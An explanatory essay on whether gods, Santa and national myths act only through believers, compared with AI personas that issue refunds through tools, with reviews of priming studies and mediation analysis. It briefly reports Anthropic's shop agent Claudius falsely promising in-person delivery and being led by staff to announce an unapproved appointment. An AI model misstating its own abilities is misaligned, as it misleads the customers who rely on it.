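# Gods, Myths and AI Personas: Which Figures Act Only Through Their Believers

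## What believed-in figures are and why AI personas raise a question about them

Gods, saints, Santa Claus and the founders in national legends are believed-in figures, meaning that some people believe they are real, or treat them as real, and act accordingly. On a naturalistic account, which allows no causes outside nature, such figures change the world only through people who believe in them or go along with believers. An AI persona is a character with a name, a manner and apparent aims that appears in the output of a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies now connect these characters to payment systems, message channels and files, and some of the results do not depend on anyone believing in the character.

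A parent buys a wooden train, writes "from Santa" on the label and puts it under the tree once the child is asleep. The parent does not believe in Santa, but the child does, and the parent wants to keep it that way. Elsewhere, an online shop sends a customer the wrong kettle. While the shop's employees are asleep, its AI support agent, Ava, checks the order, provides a return address and refunds the money. The shop example is invented, but Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, reported that Amazon's cloud business offers agents that do each of these things, and that they turn to a human only when a refund exceeds the limit the company has approved or when the case needs human judgment. This is Amazon's own description of a feature it announced the day of the report.

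An effect is belief-mediated if it happens only through what people believe about the figure, and direct if it would still happen if nobody believed anything about the figure. If no child or adult believed anything about Santa, nobody would write his name on the label. The secrecy also depends on belief, and perhaps so does the choice of toy, if the child asked for it in a letter. The train might arrive anyway, since parents have other reasons to buy presents, so it is necessary to specify which effect is meant. The refund is a direct effect, because it goes through whether the customer takes Ava for a woman, a program or nothing at all. The customer may not even need to complain. According to the vendor, as Wheatley reports, the software can start a return when it detects a customer browsing the returns pages, before the customer opens a chat.

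The novelist Philip K. Dick proposed a similar test, defining reality as "that which, when you stop believing in it, doesn't go away." The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns discusses this line in a post on the philosopher David Chalmers's book *Reality+*, and adds that Santa has no causal power, although the stories about him do. The blogger also applies the test to Joe Biden, who would still exist if everyone stopped believing in him but would lose most of his power. One figure can therefore have some effects that depend on belief and others that don't, so the definitions sort effects better than they sort figures.

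### How a language model comes to present a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces the character to how developers build these systems. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Much of that text has people in it. For example, a story might have Linda ask her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants, and so it learns to produce characters. Developers then lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. In the second phase, post-training, they adjust the model to make those turns more helpful and accurate.

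The Assistant is thus a character in a text that the model writes. *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose aims and beliefs we can discuss although he is not real. The same model can present very different characters. In one example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge. Its ordinary reply introduced "Judge LawBot", an AI. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it away from the Assistant character, the reply began "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

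It is unsettled how much of the model's behaviour the character explains. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the model has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the model resembles a simulation engine that only works out what the Assistant would probably do, so any agency belongs to the character. They do not claim to know which view is closer to the truth.

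### How the text turns into acts

Text by itself moves only its readers. To make it move anything else, developers run the model in a loop with other software:

1. A developer writes the instructions (the persona's name, its job, a goal) and a list of tools, with the exact format for using each.
2. The model produces text. Part of it may be a tool call, a command that other software executes, with details such as an order number and an amount.
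3. An ordinary program finds the command and carries it out. It changes a price, say, or sends a payment.
4. The program adds the result to the model's input, the model produces more text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it.

A language model that runs in such a loop, choosing steps and carrying them out with tools, is an AI agent. What it can do depends on what the third step connects to. For example, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Anthropic reported, Claudius could keep notes, write to customers on the messaging platform Slack and change prices at the automated checkout. It also had an email tool that could not send real emails. A price change applied to the next buyer, whatever that person thought of Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes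 a second phase, in which the company added a web browser and a tool for creating payment links but still withheld a payment interface so that a human would check every purchase.

Claudius also once told a customer that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It had no tool for doing this, so at most the claim could have made someone who believed it wait by the fridge. The same persona had direct effects through its tools and other effects that depended on people believing what it said.

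### Whether the persona does any of the work

A bare name like Ava probably makes no difference here, as a sceptic could point out, because the model and its software would send the refund under any name or none. But a fuller description of a character can matter. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment by Berglund and others (2023), who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, even though the training included no examples of German replies. The description changed the model's behaviour without any person having to believe it.

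The shop offers weaker evidence. In the second phase, its operators gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash who served as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributed the two agents' shared weaknesses to their running on the same underlying model. The new role seems to have changed the form the generosity took more than the tendency to be generous. The company was also changing tools and models during this phase, so the figures cannot isolate the role's effect.

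One might reply that the model in the Pangolin case has taken the believer's place, because it represents the character and acts on that representation. Under the definitions above, the result is still direct, since only people's beliefs count. But that is a stipulation, and the cases are alike in one real respect: a persona description needs a machine to carry it out, much as a story about Santa needs a mind.

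It is also disputed whether such a character exists at all. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that it is an illusion that users project, because each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and nothing persists behind the replies. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that he looks for the character in the wrong place. They argue that the user and the model sustain it together, each modelling what it would do next, as two players sustain a queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. They call it real because attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation better than any workable description of the hardware. They contrast it with Frodo, whose book cannot reply to a reader, and with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, which can never surprise him. Their case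 rests on the premise that a thing has a mind if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well, and they grant that a critic may reject this. The refund is paid whichever side is right.

### Three things that "belief" can mean

Believing in a figure can mean believing that it exists, as a child believes in Santa or a worshipper in a god, or believing that what it says is true. A person can hold one belief without the other. A worshipper can be certain that God exists and doubt the prophet who claims to speak for him. Someone can also follow a chatbot's advice about a rash without thinking that anybody is there.

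Collective acceptance is people's shared practice of treating something as valid, whatever each of them privately believes. Money is the standard example. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the interviewer Bruce Edwards in 2024 that money is "the only story that everybody believes", and that everything collapses when people stop believing it. Harari uses "believes" loosely here. A shopkeeper who agrees with him that a banknote is worthless paper will still take it, because she expects the baker to take it from her. A currency fails when people no longer expect others to accept it.

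People can also go along with national myths and religions without believing them. Japan has a public holiday on 11 February, the traditional date on which Jimmu, its legendary first emperor, took the throne in 660 BC. Some Japanese people may think Jimmu lived, and some may trust the chronicles in detail, but a clerk who does neither still gets the day off. Where the law recognises church weddings, an atheist in the tax office will treat the couple as married. Santa is different because the parent who writes his name on the gift label is pretending. A note becomes money when enough people treat it as money, but Santa does not become the buyer of the train however many parents label gifts this way.

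Ava's refund depends heavily on acceptance. The bank and the next merchant must treat a changed number as money, and the shop must treat the agent's command as its own decision. None of this is belief about Ava, so the refund counts as a direct effect of the agent, even though it would be worthless in a world without banks. People can also refuse acceptance. According to Anthropic, during a vote on a name for the shop's new chief executive, staff members led Claudius to announce that one of them, Mihir, had won the job itself. The project's overseers did not accept this, and the job went to Cash.

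### The believer's objection

Many religious people reject the premise that gods act only through their believers. They hold that God made the world and sustains it, hears prayers and sometimes intervenes, and that God did much of this before there were any believers. On that view, God affects the world directly. The premise follows from naturalism, which these people deny, so it cannot serve as an argument against them.

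Evidence about belief would not settle the matter either. If a study showed that prayer changes people's conduct only through their beliefs, a theologian who holds that God acts through creatures could still accept all its findings. The naturalistic claim is best read as a conditional: if there are no causes outside nature, then anything gods do in the world is done by people.

A believer can still use most of the same distinctions. A Christian will usually explain Zeus's influence on Athens just as a naturalist would, and can agree that faith led a hospital's founders to build it. They disagree about whether human actions account for all of God's influence, but they need not disagree about Santa or Ava.

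### What a judgment of a case requires

Anyone who wants to judge a particular case has to answer a run of questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How much does belief in the figure change what people do?
2. Does the effect in question pass through that belief, or would it occur without it?
3. Which people built the figure, operate it or speak for it, and who has the legal power to decide in its name?
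4. Where several agents had a hand in one act, what share belongs to each?
5. If the figure seems to act by itself, how much of that impression comes from the figure, and how much from the readiness of adults and children to see minds?
6. Which effects of an AI persona need believers, and do the others make it a new kind of agent among people who share information?
7. How should someone act towards a figure they take to be fictional when its effects are real?

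## How much belief in gods, Santa Claus and national myths changes behaviour

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of belief in a figure by taking two similar groups of people, making one group believe, and comparing how the groups behave. But they can't make people believe on demand. Instead, they can present a story or a few religious words and hope that these affect behaviour through belief, or they can compare existing believers with everyone else. Most disputes about the evidence concern the difference between what the researchers controlled and the belief they wanted to study.

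### An invisible princess in an empty chair

The psychologists Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram invented "Princess Alice", an invisible figure no child could have heard of, for an experiment that Bering describes in Scientific American's *Imaginary Presidents and Imaginary Gods*. Sixty-eight children aged five to nine threw Velcro balls at a target for a prize. The rules required them to stand behind a line about six feet away, with their backs to the target, and throw with the wrong hand, which made the game nearly impossible. Once a child had shown that they understood the rules, the experimenter left the room for three minutes and watched through a hidden camera. The researchers randomly assigned each child to play alone, with a quiet adult watching from a chair, or with an empty chair where, the experimenter said, Princess Alice was sitting.

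The children who played alone cheated most, and nearly half of them walked up to the board and stuck the ball on by hand. Children in the room with Alice behaved about as well as those with a real adult, but statistically this held only for the children who said they believed in her. The sceptics cheated as often as the children who played alone, although most of the children who cheated in Alice's room ran a hand across her chair first. According to the abstract of *Princess Alice is watching you* (2011), how long children held out before cheating depended on whether they said they believed in her.

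The experimenters decided which children heard the story but not which of them believed it, so believers and sceptics may have differed from the start. Suppose the story had no effect, and that in every group 60% of the children are cautious and 20% of those cheat, while the other 40% are impulsive and 70% of those cheat. Then 40% of every group cheats. If the cautious children are the ones who tell a friendly experimenter that they believe in Princess Alice, only 20% of believers will cheat. That is half the rate among children who played alone, so belief in Alice will seem to have halved cheating when it had no effect.

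By the same arithmetic, if the story did nothing, the sceptics should have cheated far more often than the children who played alone (70% against 40%). Bering reports that they cheated about equally often, which favours a real effect. But each condition had only about 23 children, and the groups were smaller still once the researchers split them by belief, so the study was too small to distinguish the two explanations reliably.

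Ashley King, a graduate student at the University of Arizona, tested the effect of Princess Alice again with a different task. Patheos' *Do kids have to be taught about the supernatural?* (2012) summarises her study of 124 children aged four to eight. Half of them watched a video of a woman who called herself Princess Alice and said she would stay, invisibly, throughout the test. The others saw the same woman in jeans, introducing herself as a friend. Each child then had to guess numbers on the bottom of hidden blocks, and the experimenter left the room for three minutes. Most children soon peeked, and Alice made no significant difference. The older children who thought she was watching took about twice as long to peek, but that difference was not significant either. Tom Rees, who wrote the post, suspects it would have been significant if the seven- and eight-year-olds had been pooled. He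 may be right, but choosing age groups after seeing the results makes it easier to find differences that are due to chance.

King's thesis, *Development of inhibition*, also reports that children who were better at working out what other people think and know were more likely to say they believed in Alice. The self-sorted groups of believers and sceptics therefore differed in something besides belief, and children with this skill may also be quicker to see that an adult could find out.

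In *Why children really believe in Santa*, the psychologist Rohan Kapitany calls the original evidence that the story influenced the children "very weak" and says that he and others have failed to replicate it. He thinks the adults made too little effort to convince the children. If so, we may learn little from the failed replications about belief in Santa or a god, which adults support with years of songs, meals and ceremonies.

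Children may also hold back without believing that anyone is watching. Kiderra, in *Invisible Barriers Cut Down on Cheating*, reports experiments in which a see-through partition reduced cheating on tests, and so did a pretend one. Some of the restraint in Alice's room could have come from an adult signalling that rules applied. Bering mentions an earlier experiment with adults, in which students who heard that someone had recently seen a ghost in the room cheated less when left alone. A ghost, unlike a barrier, could be watching, but this experiment again compared people who heard a story with people who didn't.

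### Reminders of a watching God

Most religious adults already believe in a god, so experimenters need only remind them of that god. Greenway and Barrett, in *Theology and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, describe how this might work: someone who knows that no human can see an act may still consider that a deity can, and that there may be consequences.

In *God Is Watching You*, Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) tested whether reminders of God make people more generous. Participants arranged jumbled words into sentences, and some participants' sentences included words such as "divine" and "sacred". This technique, called priming, brings an idea to mind without drawing attention to it. Everyone then played an anonymous dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to leave for a stranger. Participants given the religious words left more. In a second experiment,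 words about juries, courts and police raised giving by about as much. A reminder of God may therefore work in the same way as a reminder of any authority that holds people to account.

Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with many more people, using a method of analysis they had committed to in advance, and found no effect on giving. But in a meta-analysis of religious-priming studies, Shariff, Willard and colleagues (2015) found an effect on generous and cooperative behaviour that remained after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers to leave failures unpublished. They found no reliable effect on people who were not religious, as one would expect if the words work by activating an existing belief.

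Van Elk and colleagues (2015) then reanalysed the same data with two other corrections for publication bias. The effect disappeared under one correction but remained under the other. They concluded that pooling studies could not settle the question and that doing so would take a large, preregistered replication.

In a much-cited experiment by Mazar and colleagues, people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not inflate their scores on a number puzzle, although they had the chance. Verschuere et al. (2018) combined 25 direct replications, with 5,786 participants in all, and did not reproduce the effect. The main analysis covered 19 of the replications and 4,674 people. Those with a chance to cheat claimed an average of 0.11 more solved puzzles after the moral reminder than after a neutral one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.31, so if the reminder reduced cheating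 at all, it probably did so by less than a tenth of a puzzle per person. The Commandments are a list of rules and need not make anyone feel watched, so the result doesn't refute the idea that belief in a watching God changes behaviour.

### Gods who know and punish

Priming studies mostly test students, for a few minutes at a time. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) instead studied communities that included hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Tyvans in Siberia and villagers in Fiji. They asked people how much their gods know about what humans do and how readily the gods punish it, and had them play a game in which they could cheat without being caught.

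People who described their gods as more knowing and more punishing gave more coins to distant strangers of their own religion in a game where they could cheat without being caught. Each player sat alone with a pile of coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup might be for the player and the other for the stranger. For each coin, the player silently picked a cup and rolled the die. If one colour came up, the coin went into the cup the player had picked, and if the other came up, it went into the other cup. Nobody else knew which cup the player had picked, so nobody could catch a cheat. Over many rolls, honest play should put about half the coins in each cup, so if a whole group's own cups received more than that, some of its members had broken the rule.

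*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang and colleagues, 2019) extended the work and found that people who rated their gods as more watchful and punishing favoured their own locality less and shared more with distant believers of the same faith. How they treated people of other religions varied from place to place. *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that some religious beliefs support the norms a population needs for cooperation.

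These effects, if they are real, do not come from belief in just any god. The review *Religion and Morality* notes that many Greek, Roman, Chinese and Hindu gods took no interest in whether people treated each other well. In many traditions, the gods watch mainly for breaches of ritual and badly performed sacrifices. Belief in such a god might make people more careful about sacrifices without making them more honest with coins.

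A more basic limit is that the researchers didn't assign belief in these gods to anyone. They found that people's existing beliefs correlated with how they played, which doesn't show that the beliefs changed how they played.

### When piety and good conduct go together

People often wrongly credit a figure with differences in its believers' behaviour. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* finds lower crime in countries where more people believe in hell and higher crime where more believe in heaven. It compares countries as they are, so the word "effects" in its title encourages readers to make that mistake. The paper also describes research in which university students who believed in an angry, punishing God tended to cheat least on an academic task, while those who believed in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more. The student result held after the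 researchers controlled for other plausible explanations.

Belief in hell may well deter people, but the same statistics could arise in other ways. Strict parents might raise children who both picture a strict God and follow rules. People who already cheat might find a forgiving God more appealing, so their conduct would shape their belief. Countries also differ in their police, their wealth and how honestly they count crimes, and researchers can only control for the differences they have measured.

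*A Call to Honesty*, a study of religious priming among Muslims in the Middle East, notes that many years of research have found little association between how religious people are and how much they cheat. Belief could still affect conduct. It might do so only when something brings it to mind, which a questionnaire about general religiousness would miss. A weak overall correlation can also hide opposite effects, as it would if belief in a punishing God restrained people and belief in a forgiving God let them excuse their own cheating.

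The remedy is to study cases where exposure to the figure is random or nearly random. Researchers still need a separate test to show that any effect on behaviour comes from belief.

### Santa and the naughty list

Many parents assume that children behave better when they think Santa is watching. There is little research on this, and UT News' *Is Believing in Santa Bad or Good for Kids* (2020) calls the work on the benefits of believing "sparse".

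In an early experiment on generosity, *The role of fantasy figures in the regulation of young children's behavior*, Dixon and Hom (1984) asked kindergarten and first-grade children, around Easter, to tell stories about Santa, the Easter Bunny or pets. Each child received nine pieces of gum for the story and could then give some to disabled children. First-graders who had talked about Santa gave more than those who had talked about the Bunny or pets. The topic made no difference among kindergartners.

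Stories about the Easter Bunny did not have the same effect as talking about Santa, although he also brings treats. This counts against the explanation that talking about Santa makes children think of presents. Santa also judges children, so the finding fits the naughty-list theory. However, the experimenters varied what the children talked about, not whether they believed, and the difference appeared in only one of two school years.

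*Children's Belief in Santa Claus and Moral Behavior* describes three studies, from 2019, 2021 and 2022, in which more than 400 participants reported on the everyday behaviour of children aged four to nine, first up to six weeks before Christmas and again in the week before it. The children behaved slightly better as Christmas approached. How much the family took part in Christmas rituals, such as trees and decorations, songs and special foods, predicted this improvement, but belief in Santa alone did not. The link was with unprompted good behaviour. Explicit reminders of Santa from parents made no difference, nor did the parents' mood or the amount of free time. The NZ Herald reported that rituals were more likely to matter if they took more effort and stood out more from the rest of the year.

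This is poor support for the idea that Santa's naughty list improves behaviour, because the threat should work best on children who believe in him and just after someone has repeated it. It also doesn't show that having a Christmas tree makes children behave better, because parents reported both the rituals and the behaviour, and nobody randomly assigned families to go without a tree. Parents who spend December baking with a child may make the child kinder, or may just have more chances to notice kindness. So far, nobody has shown that believing in Santa, by itself, makes children behave better.

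### A national myth on tour

Researchers can hardly assign a founding legend to a country, but the release of *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) gave them something close to that experiment. The film retold the American Civil War and its aftermath with the Ku Klux Klan as the white South's rescuers. It toured the United States for about five years and reached counties at different times, so economists could compare places before and after it arrived.

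Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film came to a county. Distributors may have sent it where racial hatred was already growing, so to study the Klan's later growth, Ang used the locations of theatres that existed before the film came out. Towns with a suitable theatre were more likely to get the film, presumably for reasons that had little to do with the Klan. Counties that got the film for this reason had more Klan support in the 1920s. However, theatre towns may have differed from other towns in ways that also helped the Klan recruit, in which case the film may not explain the difference in support.

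Esposito and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, studied the same screenings and found that public language became more patriotic and less divisive between North and South, and that more men enlisted in the army. In their account, the film's racist myth reconciled white Northerners and Southerners by giving them a common enemy.

This is the strongest causal evidence here that a myth can change behaviour on a large scale, in this case violence and enlistment. But the economists measured the effects of a film's arrival and did not observe what each viewer believed. Some viewers may have come to accept the film's version of history. Others may have already held its views and learned from the cheering in the theatre how many of their neighbours shared them. Learning that their town would applaud a mob would give them a new reason to join one, even if their opinion of the Klan had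 not changed.

### Why people who do not believe go along

A lot of behaviour around gods and myths may come from people acting on what they think others believe and will do.

In an invented example, a baker closes her shop on the feast day of her town's patron saint, although she does not believe in him. She might close because she thinks her customers believe and would take offence. The town might fine anyone who opens, and the official who collects the fine need not believe either, as long as he expects trouble for letting her off. Or the whole town might be at the procession, leaving nobody to buy bread. In that last case the custom would work as money does and could continue after the last believer had died.

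To put numbers on the first reason, suppose opening on the feast day would earn her £150, and that she would lose £1,000 over the year if every customer took offence and left. If a share *p* of her trade would leave, she loses £1,000 × *p*, so she does better to close whenever *p* is above 15%. Her decision depends on her estimate of *p*. If devout customers now account for 5% of her trade but nobody says so aloud, she may go on assuming 30% and keep the shop shut. The butcher across the street sees her shop closed and raises his own estimate. Anyone who estimates belief in the saint by counting closed shops will then get far too high a number.

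Researchers can separate these motives by asking people in a private survey what they believe and what they think their neighbours believe. The baker would give two very different answers. If she then learned how many of her neighbours actually believe and opened her shop the next year, her mistaken estimate had been keeping it shut. If she stayed closed, a fine or a lack of customers would more likely be the reason. Her own belief in the saint doesn't affect her decision in any of these cases, so making her more sceptical wouldn't change it.

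Children's belief in Santa depends on people who don't believe in him. An article from Carleton University, written in Santa's voice, reports that few children over seven and a half still believe, and that those who have stopped think other children should be encouraged to. Former believers thus join the adults who maintain the custom. Their help may matter more than it seems, because children can take it as evidence that Santa is real. Kapitany draws on Joe Henrich's theory that children judge whether adults mean what they say by how much trouble the adults take over it. Parents who put out milk and biscuits and bring a tree indoors take more trouble than a lie would seem to justify, so the child reasonably concludes that they believe in Santa.

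## Testing whether an effect passes through belief

The studies of *The Birth of a Nation* did not settle how much of the film's effect came from viewers believing its version of history. Statisticians use mediation analysis to study such questions. A mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect, and here the mediator is belief.

The test has four steps:

1. Name the effect as something countable, such as the share of visitors to a shrine who leave a gift.
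2. Choose the cause, and say what its absence would look like.
3. Draw the paths from the cause to the effect, and mark those that run through somebody's belief.
4. Keep the cause in place, set belief to the level it would have had without the cause, and ask how much of the effect remains.

The effect that remains when people's beliefs are held fixed is direct, and the rest is belief-mediated. The first difficulty is choosing the cause, because "the saint" could mean a being in heaven, a character in a legend, or a guide's particular telling of that legend.

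### What a cause has to be

James Woodward defends an interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if the right kind of change to X would change Y. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses the example of a barometer. The barometer's reading and a coming storm both depend on air pressure, so the reading predicts the storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle.

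The right kind of change is an intervention, which has to meet four conditions. It alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route. It must leave Y's other causes as they were. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because the attention encourages them. Handing out the drug affected their recovery through the attention, so it was not an intervention on the drug. Someone who brings a saint's legend to a village and serves free soup at every telling has the same problem, since the soup may bring in gifts by itself.

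Nobody needs to be able to carry out the intervention. There may be no way to change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way, but physicists can still work out what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed. Woodward favours requiring only that the imagined change make sense and that we have grounds for saying what would follow. Turning a raven into a lizard fails this requirement because we have no idea what it would mean for the same animal to be a raven and then a lizard.

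### God, character or telling

Such a test works poorly when the cause is a god. A naturalist thinks the god is never present, while a theist who holds that God sustains everything thinks that without God there would be no visitors to leave gifts, so the two cannot agree on a comparison. A believer might suggest testing something narrower, such as whether the saint answers a particular prayer. This at least makes sense as a change, but nobody can bring it about, and unlike with the moon, there is no agreed theory of what would follow.

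A character may seem a better candidate, since there can be a character called Zeus even if there is no god. The philosopher Saul Kripke treated fictional and mythical characters as abstract objects, which have no location in space, and held that their existence depends on the stories and myths people produce. *Creature Features* (Tillman and Spencer 2024) quotes his summary of this view and lists Amie Thomasson among the philosophers who accept that creatures of myth exist. Thomasson considers characters to be artifacts, made by people and dependent on their minds. As *Interactive Fictional Characters as Causally Active Abstract Artifacts* (Kopelowitz 2024) explains her view, a novel's hero would still exist if every copy were burned, but not if everyone forgot him.

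Philosophers disagree about whether gods belong on this list. Nathan Salmón argues that people make up both myths and fictions, and that the main difference is whether they believe the story or only make-believe it. On his view, if Sherlock Holmes exists as a character, so does a god. Tillman and Spencer reply that Arthur Conan Doyle meant to create a character, whereas the astronomer Le Verrier meant to describe something that already existed when he proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier was wrong, and in their view he did not accidentally create an abstract Vulcan. They also deny that the Roman god Vulcan exists. If they are right, some gods do not exist even as characters, so they cannot cause anything.

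Many philosophers who accept that fictional characters exist still deny that these characters do anything. Kopelowitz calls this the orthodox view, counts Thomasson among those who hold it, and argues against it in an undergraduate thesis about characters from Dungeons and Dragons. Players invent such a character, speak for it, and roll dice to find out whether its actions succeed. When Kopelowitz's barbarian, Princess Reverie Nix, swings her axe and the roll is high enough, she gains the new property of having hit her enemy. Kopelowitz reasons that people make these characters for a game and that playing it changes the characters, so the characters must be capable of causal interaction. The characters also seem to affect the players, who put on accents, roll dice and get upset.

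An obvious objection is that the players, the dice and the spoken words cause the whole effect. Kopelowitz replies that someone who says Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, inspired readers to try archery can go on to praise her skill with a bow. A remark about the black ink of her name would change the subject from the character to the printed page. Kopelowitz concludes that the credit belongs to Katniss and not to the copies. But this is evidence about what the speaker means, not about what caused the effect. People also say that the number thirteen makes hotels skip a floor, and few of them conclude that numbers have causal powers.

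Kopelowitz concedes that a player who announces an axe blow may only be making something true in the story, but replies that characters are their properties, so adding a property changes the character. This reply draws on the philosopher Simon Evnine, although, by Kopelowitz's account, Evnine holds that a character is distinct from the properties that make it up. Even if the reply succeeds, it explains only how players could affect a character, not how the character could affect the players other than through what they say and imagine.

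An interventionist can accept the sentence about Katniss without settling any of this. That sentence implies that fewer readers would have tried archery if the books had made her a poor shot, which is a claim about changing the books. Woodward (2015) presents interventionism as a contribution to method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is, so an investigator can use it without deciding whether Santa is an abstract object.

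Treating the character as the cause is also impractical. If a character lasts as long as somebody remembers it, removing it means erasing every memory of it, and the beliefs would go too. Anyone who wants to change a character has to change what people say, write, paint or perform, so it is more useful to treat those tellings and images as the cause. Examples are the legend that the guide recites, the name on the gift label, and the text that describes a persona to a language model.

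The investigator still has to specify what remains when no one tells the legend. A shrine without its legend could be a locked building or an open one with a plain sign, and the two would collect very different amounts in donations.

### The direct and indirect effects

Let X be 1 if the figure is present, meaning that someone tells its story or runs the persona, and 0 if not. M is a person's belief, also 1 or 0, and Y is the outcome, such as leaving a gift. M(1) is what the person would believe with the figure present, and M(0) is what they would believe without it. Y(1,M(0)) is what they would do if the figure were present but they believed what they would have believed without it. E[ ] means the average over everyone.

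- Total effect: E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1,M(0))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(1,M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, because E[Y(1,M(0))] appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the direct effect with sex discrimination in hiring. Sex may affect an applicant's qualifications, which affect who gets the job, but a court asks only whether the employer would have decided differently about the same person, with the same qualifications, if their sex had been different. In the shrine's case, the legend corresponds to the applicant's sex and belief to the qualifications.

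*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) defines the direct effect as above but the indirect effect as E[Y(0,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]. This is the average change in the outcome when the cause stays absent but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the cause present. Pearl's two effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not always in others. The pair of effects in the list goes back to 1992 work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called them the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. Some later works, including *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), call them "natural" effects.

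### A shrine and a refund persona

Both of these cases are invented. A guide at a shrine tells visitors that its saint heals the sick. Sixty percent of those who hear the legend believe it. Half of the believers leave a gift, and so do 10% of the others. When the same building opens without the legend, nobody believes that the saint heals, and 10% of visitors leave a gift.

With the legend, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Without it, the average is 0.10, so the total effect is 0.24, or 24 extra gifts per hundred visitors. Visitors who heard the legend but did not believe it gave at a rate of 10%. If everyone would give at that rate after hearing the legend without believing it, then E[Y(1,M(0))], the average that would remain without belief, is 0.10. The direct effect is therefore 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, and the indirect effect is the full 0.24.

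In the other case, a shop replaces its web form with a named persona that can issue refunds. Half the customers think the persona is a person. 40% of those customers get a refund, compared with 30% of the rest. With the old form, 10% of customers got a refund, and nobody thought the form was a person.

The average refund rate with the persona is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the total effect is 0.25. By the same reasoning as before, 30% of customers would have received refunds if none had taken the persona for a person. The direct effect is therefore 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, or four-fifths of the total, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.

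The result depends on which belief the investigator counts. Customers who know that the persona is software may still believe that it can pay them, and might not ask for a refund if they thought it couldn't. The 0.20 is direct only with respect to the belief that the persona is a person. To show that refunds would go out whatever customers believed about the persona, the shop would have to include the belief that it can pay in M, or look at refunds that the software starts by itself.

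The result also depends on whose belief the investigator counts. Suppose 20% of the shrine's unbelievers gave after hearing the legend, because their devout neighbours were watching. The calculation would then show a direct effect of 0.10. But these gifts depend on the neighbours' belief and would stop if nobody believed. To test for a direct effect in the sense used here, the investigator has to set everyone's belief to zero at once, rather than one visitor's at a time.

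The total effect can also be small because two large effects partly cancel out. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely. The pill may therefore raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. Customers who think they are talking to a person might likewise feel awkward about pressing a complaint. If only 10% of them got refunds and the other figures stayed the same, the total effect of the persona would be 0.10, made up of a direct effect of 0.20 and an indirect effect of −0.10.

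### When figure and belief work only together

Suppose half the shop's customers had wrongly thought a person was reading the old web form, and still only 10% got refunds. The belief would then have no effect by itself and would help only when there was a persona to respond to it. Pearl's indirect effect would be 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, although the calculation above gave 0.05.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) sets out the division of the total effect that goes with Pearl's indirect effect. It counts everything else as direct, which here is the full 0.25. The shrine's result changes even more. If believers in the saint gave no more than anyone else when nobody told the legend, this division would make the whole 0.24 direct, so the investigator would reach the opposite answer from the same data.

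The disagreement is over gifts that need both the legend and the belief. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compare two kinds of disease. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and in their simplified example the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. Heavy radiation can permanently damage the reproductive organs, which may cause infertility even after the exposure has ended. Belief in a saint could work either way. If visitors kept leaving gifts after the guide stopped telling the legend, belief alone would be enough, like the radiation damage. The gifts would need the legend as well if visitors stopped leaving them.

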